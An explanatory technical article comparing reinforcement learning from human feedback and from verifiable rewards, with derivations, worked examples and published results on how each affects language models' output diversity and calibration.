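# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and from verifiable rewards: differences in calibration and behaviour

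## The two training methods and the meaning of calibration

A large language model starts out as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Base models continue text but do not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train them further. Much of this training uses two forms of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that a second model, trained on human judgments, predicts people would prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model for answers that pass an automatic check, such as matching the known solution to a mathematics problem.

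Both methods make models more useful, but they can also change how confident a model is in its answers. These changes may differ because one method rewards answers that people prefer and the other rewards answers that pass a check. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred answers 80% confidence, about eighty of them are right. People rely on this match when they must decide which answers to act on and which to pass to a human expert.

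RLHF is the older method. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues used it to train simulated robots and programs playing Atari games. People compared pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and the system worked out a reward function from their choices. Collecting 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of labour, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the whole range of requests that customers send to a language model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name RLVR in *Tülu 3*, though they acknowledge that others had already rewarded models for correct mathematics. Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how much such a reward alone could improve a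 base model.

### RLHF, step by step

InstructGPT, built by Ouyang and colleagues, is still a good guide to the procedure. They hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, and began with the base model GPT-3. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers written by the labelers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), involves no reinforcement learning.

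Next, the team sampled several answers from its models for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a labeler ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst. Ranking is a quick way to gather data because a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which was a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer removed so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r.

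The link between that number and the labelers' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, points out that the 2017 work used the same formula, with each score being a sum over the steps of a stretch of behaviour.

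The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scale has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted it so that the labelers' own example answers averaged 0. The formula also gives each answer a single score for all labelers, so a pair of answers that divides the labelers evenly gets nearly equal scores, as does a pair for which nobody has much of a preference. Disagreement was not rare, as two labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. The reward models did about as well as a second labeler, predicting 72% of the choices of labelers whose data they were trained on and 70% of the choices of other labelers.

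Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model receives a prompt, writes an answer, and gets the reward model's score for it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then shifts the model's probabilities towards answers that scored better than expected, in steps of limited size. No human judges these answers. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and over the model's own answers, is

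r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π₀ the probability under a fixed reference model, here the one that had only had supervised fine-tuning. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. Its purpose is to limit over-optimisation. A reward model is a fallible stand-in for the labelers, and a language model that strays far from familiar text may find answers that score well and that nobody would like. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small β gives it room.

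Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. These results measure the approval of a particular group of people, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to their labelers and to the researchers who instructed them. They do not claim to have captured human values in general.

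### DPO, a shortcut

RLHF of this kind is laborious. It needs a separate reward model, and it needs a training loop in which the language model keeps producing fresh text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does without both. The trick is algebraic, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lays out the steps. The KL-penalised problem above has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. Turn that equation around and the reward becomes a function of the two models' probabilities:

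r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the last term cancels, because both answers share a prompt. What remains is a loss that one can compute directly from a pair of answers, A (preferred) and B (rejected):

loss = −log σ( β log[π(A) / π₀(A)] − β log[π(B) / π₀(B)] ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of A relative to B, measured against the reference model. Because this is ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of pairs, DPO is not, strictly speaking, reinforcement learning. But it uses the same kind of data and the same model of preference as RLHF, and researchers often group the two together. The term "preference training" covers both.

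### RLVR, step by step

Lambert and colleagues describe RLVR as the RLHF objective with the reward model replaced by a checking function. They kept the KL penalty and PPO. The function gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. They set this reward to 10, while most later work uses 1. Their roughly 30,000 training prompts all came with some means of checking the response. For school mathematics, a program extracts the last number in the answer and compares it with the known solution. For instructions such as "write exactly three paragraphs", a program tests whether the text meets the requirement.

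The gains were modest and mostly on tasks where the checks applied. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH set. The 70-billion-parameter model did not improve on GSM8K, where its accuracy was already 93.5%. Using the check alone worked better than adding a reward model's score to it.

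Most RLVR experiments now use a different algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a clean example because DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning or preference data. One training step works as follows.

1. Take a question with a known answer, and sample a group of 16 attempts from the current model. Each consists of written-out reasoning (a chain of thought) followed by a final answer.
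2. Check each final answer by program. A correct one earns 1 and a wrong one 0. DeepSeek added a small-print reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.
3. Compare each reward rᵢ with the rest of its group to get the attempt's advantage, Aᵢ:

 Aᵢ = [rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)] / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

4. Raise the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lower it in attempts with a negative one. As in PPO, a clipping rule limits how far one update can go.

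Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be about +3.87, because a correct attempt gets more weight when successes are rarer. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the correctness check on that question.

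The group average replaces PPO's value model, a second network of similar size that predicts, partway through an answer, how much reward the whole answer will earn. *DeepSeek-R1* argues for dropping the value model because it uses extra memory and computation, and because this prediction is nearly impossible for long chains of thought, in which the model being trained may later revise or contradict what it wrote first.

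This procedure checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. Even so, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning grew during training, making its answers much longer. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Models that write a long chain of thought before they answer are now called reasoning models.

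The two methods use the KL penalty differently. In RLHF it guards against a reward model that is only roughly right. With a programmed check there is less to guard against, and DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient β to only 0.001. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift from a recent version rather than from the original model. Many later experiments drop the penalty entirely. A difference found between an RLHF model and an RLVR model may therefore be partly due to training one with a strong KL penalty and the other with none.

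### Most models have had both

Few models are trained with only RLHF or only RLVR. The published recipes use several stages in sequence, and the usual labels name the last stage or the most conspicuous one. The Olmo 3 family is a good example because its developers released the model at every stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes three training lineages that start from one base model, and the table lists them alongside the models above.

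| Model | Training after the base model, in order |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | SFT, then RLHF |
| Tülu 3 | SFT, then DPO, then RLVR |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, then RLVR, then SFT, then RL with both kinds of reward |
| Olmo 3 Think | SFT on other models' reasoning, then DPO, then RLVR |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | SFT on top of Think's SFT stage, then DPO, then RLVR |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | RLVR only |

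DeepSeek-R1 is the model people most often associate with RLVR, but RLVR was only part of its training. DeepSeek started with a few thousand worked examples in a readable, conversational style, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and switched between English and Chinese. It then applied reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Next, it collected about 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of which were reasoning that had reached a correct answer, and fine-tuned on them. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps and combined the checks with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the preference rewards were used only in the final 400 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, treats this order as essential because the preference rewards became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the reasoning solid.

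That last stage raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges which of two answers is better, from 62.1 to 87.6. It raised AIME accuracy only from 78.1% to 79.8%. R1-Zero, which had no preference training, had scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 77.9% on AIME. So two models that are both called "RLVR models" can be almost equally accurate in mathematics and still differ widely in how a judge rates their answers.

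The feedback in RLHF sometimes comes from a language model instead of people. DeepSeek-V3 made the 66,000 comparisons behind DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward, judging each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled. Olmo 3 Instruct also learned in part from pairs that a GPT model had judged. In such cases, the reward reflects a model's estimate of what people like, which is one step further from people's own judgments.

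Distillation, which means fine-tuning one model on the outputs of another, causes worse confusion. Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models with names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They reason at length, are free to download and run on modest hardware, so many experiments use them as examples of RLVR. They are in fact products of supervised imitation. According to the appendix of *DeepSeek-R1*, the team fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models for two to three passes over the 800,000 examples. The checks did decide which reasoning examples went into the data, but training never rewarded a distilled model for its own correct answers or lowered the probability of its own wrong ones. The largest of the six is even less suited to a clean comparison because it started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

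The best way to test what a reward does to a model is to compare the model before and after a single training stage. Comparing R1-Zero or Olmo 3 RL-Zero with its base model comes close to this. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 does not, because although they share a base model, they differ in several training stages and in whether they reason at length. Results from a distilled model mainly show the effects of training it to imitate another model.

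### Reading a model's confidence

A language model's answer usually doesn't include a confidence level, such as the 70% in a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, so researchers use three other methods to obtain one.

Token confidence is the probability that the model gives to the answer it produces. If it picks option B on a multiple-choice question and the token "B" had probability 0.9, its confidence is 0.9. Measuring this takes no extra computation, but it requires access to the probabilities and works best for short answers. Token confidence is harder to interpret in reasoning models because the chain of thought usually determines the answer before the model writes it. The answer's probability is then close to 1, even if the earlier reasoning expressed doubt.

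Sampling confidence is the share of repeated attempts at a question that give the same answer. If 14 of 20 attempts give the same answer, the confidence in that answer is 70%. The method takes a lot of compute, and for free-form text it needs a rule for when two differently worded answers count as the same.

Verbalised confidence is a number that the model writes when the prompt asks for one, as in "I am 85% sure". It works with any kind of answer and needs no access to the model's internals. However, the number is itself generated text, so it may not match the token probabilities or the spread of repeated samples.

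The definition of calibration is the same whichever reading one takes. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, define it as a conditional probability, meaning that among all answers given with confidence p, a fraction p should be correct.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 42 are correct, and 40 answers at 55% confidence, of which 22 are correct. Its overall accuracy is 64%. It is perfectly calibrated at the lower confidence level, where 55% of its answers are correct, but badly overconfident at the higher level, where only 70% are correct.

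Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into one number. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here that is 0.6 × |0.70 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.55 − 0.55| = 0.15. Zero would be perfect.

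The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its result, counted as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Lower scores are better. At 95% confidence, the 42 correct answers add 0.0025 each and the 18 wrong ones add 0.9025 each. At 55%, the 22 correct answers add 0.2025 each and the 18 wrong ones add 0.3025 each. The total is 26.25 across 100 answers, so the Brier score is about 0.26. Most of that comes from the 18 wrong answers at 95% confidence.

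The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest reporting gives the best expected score. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model reports q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, so the expected score is lowest when q = p. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not a proper score. With a true chance of 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.42 and reporting 100% gives 0.30, so this score rewards exaggeration. The logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper, but its penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite.

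The third common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence separates them no better than chance. In the example, AUROC is 0.58, barely above chance.

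The measures come apart as soon as one changes the reports and leaves the answers alone:

| What the model reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 60 answers, 55% on 40 | 0.15 | 0.263 | 0.58 |
| 70% on the same 60, 55% on the same 40 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.58 |
| 64% on all 100 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.50 |

Lowering the inflated reports to 70% removes the calibration error and improves the Brier score, but the model is no better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. A model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer also gets a perfect ECE, but its reports don't help anyone decide which answers to check. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is trustworthy.

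ECE can also mislead when a model claims 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE then equals its error rate, so it looks better calibrated whenever it becomes more accurate, even though it still expresses no doubt. For this reason, Yaldiz and colleagues read ECE alongside the spread of the confidence values and a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. They also put equal numbers of answers in each bin. Not every paper does this, and the choice of bins alone can change the result, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

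In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) show how much the method of measuring confidence matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with RLVR on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed, and then measured its confidence in the same answers in two ways. The ECE was almost identical, at 0.37 for verbalised confidence and 0.36 for token confidence, but the AUROC was 0.50 for verbalised confidence and 0.72 for token confidence. The model's verbalised confidence therefore gave no information about which answers were right, while its token probabilities, though inflated, still gave a fair amount.

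## What each reward pushes a model towards

RLHF and RLVR get their rewards from different sources, but the standard form of each maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty. This problem has an exact solution, so we can calculate what model either reward would produce if training succeeded completely. In both cases, the model concentrates its probability on fewer answers, and its confidence can end up far above its accuracy.

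### The best model under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt, and let q be any way of dividing probability among the possible answers y. With r(y) as the reward and π₀ as the reference model, the quantity to maximise is

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y) / π₀(y)]

The exact solution, on which DPO also relies, is the distribution π*, with Z as the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

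π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

To see why no other distribution does better, solve this for r(y), as in DPO, and put the result into the first equation. π₀ cancels, leaving

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ π*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Z does not depend on q, so J is greatest when q = π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses this proof to interpret training with a KL penalty as matching a target distribution. The reward, the reference model and β together determine the target.

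Dividing π*(A) by π*(B) removes Z and gives the most useful form of the result:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × exp[(r(A) − r(B)) / β]

The reference model sets the starting odds between two answers, and the difference in reward multiplies them. A 1-point lead in reward multiplies the odds by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

### A worked example for RLVR

Suppose a base model is given a large set of questions that its internal state does not distinguish, so it has to assign the same probabilities on every question. It gives three candidate answers, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model is perfectly calibrated, so A is correct on 60% of the questions, B on 30% and C on 10%.

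With a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the average reward over the whole set is 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. With β = 0.1, the formula gives A a weight of 0.6 × e⁶, or about 242, B a weight of 0.3 × e³, or about 6, and C a weight of 0.1 × e¹, or about 0.3. After rescaling, A has about 97% of the probability.

| Model | A | B | C | Chance that one sampled answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
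| Base model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 68% | 25% | 7% | 49% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 97% | 2% | 0.1% | 59% |
| Limit as β goes to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Training has raised the model's accuracy from 46% to 59%, but the model has learned nothing new about any question. The gain comes from giving its best guess, A, nearly every time instead of spreading its guesses. A is still right on only 60% of the questions, so the model's sampling confidence in A is 37 points too high.

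If the model can instead learn which answer belongs to which question, the correct answer earns 1 every time and the others earn 0, so nearly all the probability moves to the correct answer and high confidence is justified. Many texts may count as correct, for example several derivations of the same number. Dymetman shows that as β goes to zero, the optimum approaches the base model filtered to its correct outputs, with their relative frequencies unchanged. RLVR's overall effect on calibration should therefore depend on how much of the gain comes from solving problems and how much from committing to guesses.

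The strength of the push also depends on the starting model. Dymetman calculates that, to make 90% of outputs pass the check, β should be 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. Actual settings are often far lower. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.001, the same as DeepSeek's, and many RLVR recipes drop the penalty. With no penalty, the only optimum in the A, B and C example is to answer A every time. On questions that the model can solve, every distribution over correct outputs is then equally good, including one that always produces the same derivation.

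### A worked example for RLHF

Suppose raters compare two answers and 60% of them prefer A to B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits this split when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the optimum gives A odds of 1.5^(1/β) to 1 over B.

With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the model produces A 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1 and the model produces A about 98% of the time. As β goes to zero, B disappears, however small the majority for A. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of a 51% to 49% split, where maximising the reward with no penalty leads the model to ignore the 49% completely. They call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference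 collapse". A better reward model would not prevent it, because the reward in this example already represents the raters' split perfectly.

The match at β = 1 also depends on the reference model giving both answers equal probability. If the reference model gives A only 20%, the optimum at β = 1 gives it 27%, although most raters prefer A. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability across answers, the negative logarithm of the model's probability for its answer. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r), which reproduces the 60/40 split whatever the reference model. In their experiments with a version adapted to natural text, the divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23 under standard RLHF, and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 1.16.

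Matching the raters is not always desirable, though. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should be able to recognise the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers. Concentrating on the better answer is much of the point of preference training, but it does harm when a minority has a different and legitimate preference, or when a user takes the model's consistency as a sign that the matter is settled.

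Both rewards sharpen the model's distribution, RLVR towards the answer most likely to pass the check and RLHF towards the answer that does best in the raters' pooled judgments. These are the same answer when raters can recognise a correct answer and care about correctness, but they differ when raters find a wrong answer more appealing. A reward model may also score confident wording more highly, whether or not the content is correct.

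### What pooling the raters hides

Which answer counts as the raters' favourite depends on how the reward model combines their comparisons. A standard reward model fits a single score per answer to everyone's comparisons, with no record of who made which one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly from all the possible ones, this ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer, taken over all the alternatives.

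The Borda winner can differ from the answer that most people like best. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so it averages 70%. The reward model scores B highest, and reinforcement learning concentrates on B, although most raters would choose A. If everyone in the majority falsely ranked B last, B's average would drop to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a well-known property of the Borda count.

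Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students. Suppose that mentioning the grant is worth 10 points to each poorer student and wastes the others' time, a loss of 1 point each. If 80% of users are from high-income families, mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 1.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so RLHF would train the chatbot to omit it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone do not always contain enough information to recover the average benefit, so a better method of fitting the scores cannot fix this in general. The pooled ranking does match average benefit under some conditions, such as when raters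 differ only by random noise of the same kind for every answer.

They also tested pooling on real data, a set of comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one. The rate was 52% for a reward model trained on the helpfulness judgments, 4% for one trained on the harmlessness judgments, and 25% for one trained on both. The team did not train chatbots with these reward models. To reduce the errors, they propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In the best version, ranking responses by the low end of that range cut the rate for the combined data to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%.

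### Does the objective itself call for collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even a perfect reinforcement learning algorithm would reduce variety, because the target distribution π* is usually narrow. Researchers often attribute this loss of variety to the algorithm or to a bad reward. When rewards differ and β is small, the exponential in the formula turns a slight advantage into near-certainty. In RLVR, all correct answers get the same reward, so at the optimum they keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. If the base model writes one valid proof a thousand times more often than another, the optimum keeps that ratio at every value of β. *SAGE* (2026) also criticises RLVR for neglecting correct solutions that were rare to begin with.

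The ratio formula also suggests a fix. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, just enough to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum. The increase can be very small. For the rare proof, with β = 0.001, it is 0.001 × ln 1000, or about 0.007.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under a KL penalty with β above zero, the optimal model gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. This guarantee offers little protection against collapse, because the probability can be extremely small. In the example of the 60/40 raters, setting β to 0.001 leaves the minority's answer with a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷⁶. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to concentrate probability to maximising average reward, with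 the penalty only limiting its effect. Both worked examples fit that account, since a larger β always kept the model closer to the reference model's spread.

Dymetman has a different explanation for RLVR. The filtered base model, which is the ideal end point for a pass-or-fail reward, keeps all the variety of the base model's correct outputs. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution, but it can easily learn to repeat one correct output. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy model that writes three-symbol sequences from an alphabet of three. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it is hard for the model to match the last symbol to the first except by repeating one symbol throughout. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the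 three sequences that repeat one symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered model would have put about half of its probability on the six valid sequences whose middle symbol is different.

The two explanations are compatible, because a target can be narrow and training can also overshoot it. Neither explanation establishes how much variety large models lose in practice. Dymetman calls the argument about network limits a qualitative prediction, and a language model has far more capacity than the toy model.

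### Questions with no answer to check

*CLIPO* (2026) describes the usual checks in RLVR as unit tests for code and programs that decide whether two mathematical answers are equivalent. No such test exists for a question about a moral dilemma or the best way to console a friend, so the question produces no reward and the formula for the optimum does not apply to it. RLHF can score an answer to any question. If a model becomes more confident about moral dilemmas after RLVR on mathematics, the change must have generalised from the mathematics through the weights that all its answers share.

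*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) describes one way that could happen. A language model turns each stretch of text into a vector of features, from which its last layer computes the probabilities of the next token. These vectors tend to point in similar directions even for unrelated texts. Tomihari measured an average similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no similarity. Part of the effect of each training update depends on this similarity. When a sampled token earns a positive reward, that part of the update favours the token over all others in every other context too. Since the model mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns a high probability, its existing preferences grow stronger.

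This explains how confidence could spread but doesn't predict that it will, because the rest of the update depends on the text in more detail and can have a different effect. The analysis also applies to reinforcement learning with any reward, so it gives no reason to expect more spread from RLVR than from RLHF.

### Why cross-entropy training is different

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score applied to the text that came next. Because that score is proper, expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. In the RLVR example, the calibrated base model's probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% have an expected loss of 0.90. The sharpened model's 97%, 2% and 0.1% have an expected loss of 1.81, because its loss is large whenever B or C is right. However, the sharpened model earns a higher average reward, at 0.59 compared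 with 0.46 for the base model.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the contrast using KL divergence, which changes when one swaps its two arguments. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the divergence from the data to the model, which penalises the model for missing anything in the data. Reinforcement learning minimises the divergence from the model to π*, a version of the reference model tilted towards high reward. This penalises the model for producing anything that π* makes unlikely. GX-Chen and colleagues warn against relying, in reinforcement learning, on the common intuition that the first divergence covers every peak of a distribution and the second settles on one, because the shape of the target matters more. The choice of target also makes a large difference to calibration, since cross-entropy training moves the model towards the frequencies in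 the data, while reinforcement learning moves it towards π*.

### From token probabilities to whole answers

Training with a proper score on tokens gives a reason to expect calibrated token probabilities. The reason to expect calibration on whole answers is less obvious, because a model can express the same answer as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose and test an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample 50 responses, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They then check whether that group's answer is correct.

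Their theory connects calibration to a property called local loss optimality, which a model has if no adjustment from a given family would lower its loss on test data. For example, a model might be right only 60% of the time on questions where its largest group has a 70% share. Scaling down the probability of every wording in that group until the share is 60% would lower the cross-entropy loss on those questions by about 0.02 on average. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such remapping of its confidence would reduce its loss.

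They then assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. To make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, the model must change the probabilities of its opening words, which requires predicting where each opening leads. The adjustment is therefore easy only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it would give each answer, though it does not need to identify the correct one.

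The theory predicts that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. It also predicts that RLHF, DPO and RLVR can break calibration because none of them minimises cross-entropy, though not that they always will. Under the theory, chain of thought can break calibration even in a base model, because on a hard problem the model cannot predict its final answer until it has done the reasoning.

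Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations. They compared base models with post-trained "instruct" models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The prompts asked for a single word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics, a chain of thought.

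Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or in a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as large ones, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. These results strongly support the first prediction, but the theory applies to questions that resemble the pretraining data, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on collections of popular misconceptions. They did not test verbalised confidence.

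Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. These models had gone through different mixtures of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so their results cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of RLVR. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B isolates the training stages better. The base model and the version given only supervised fine-tuning, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than the version that was then trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory well and suggests that preference training caused the miscalibration, but the comparison covers only one model family and does not include RLVR.

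With chain of thought, the base models became unexpectedly underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common answer among the 50 attempts was almost always correct, but many attempts gave other answers. Confidence is the share of attempts that agree, so an answer given in 30 of 50 attempts gets 60% confidence, even when such answers are right nearly every time. With chain of thought, the instruct models were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problems.

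To check whether predictability was the reason, the team trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, without any reasoning, the answers the model would eventually reach on GSM8K. Where the add-on predicted these accurately, the underlying model was well calibrated. In the chain-of-thought cases, the add-ons predicted poorly and the calibration error was high.

RLVR can improve calibration when a base model is underconfident in this way. If the model's most common answer is right nearly every time but only 60% of its attempts reach it, training that moves the other attempts to that answer brings confidence closer to accuracy, even though the same sharpening made the model in the A, B and C example overconfident.

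## Confidence after training on human preferences

RLHF does not reward a model for being well calibrated. The first teams to compare models before and after RLHF measured token confidence on multiple-choice questions and found that calibration had got worse. Later experiments with verbalised confidence found a bias in reward models that can add to the problem.

### Early measurements of token probabilities

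Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied base models from the AI company Anthropic with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They showed each model questions with lettered options and read off the probability it assigned to each letter. In this format the largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. But both accuracy and calibration fell when the team replaced the last option with "none of the above".

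"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" includes a quick side experiment on models that had gone through RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness. The models looked very miscalibrated, but temperature scaling largely corrected this on three separate sets of questions. Temperature scaling raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2.5, the value used for all three sets, two options at 97% and 3% become 80% and 20%. The options stay in the same order, so the model's top choice and accuracy do not change.

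One temperature worked for all three sets, so this RLHF run probably sharpened the probabilities by a similar factor throughout and preserved most of the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could correct. For example, if training makes a wrong option the most probable, it remains the most probable after temperature scaling. *DiCal* (2026) also proposes a way to correct a post-trained model's confidence without changing its parameters.

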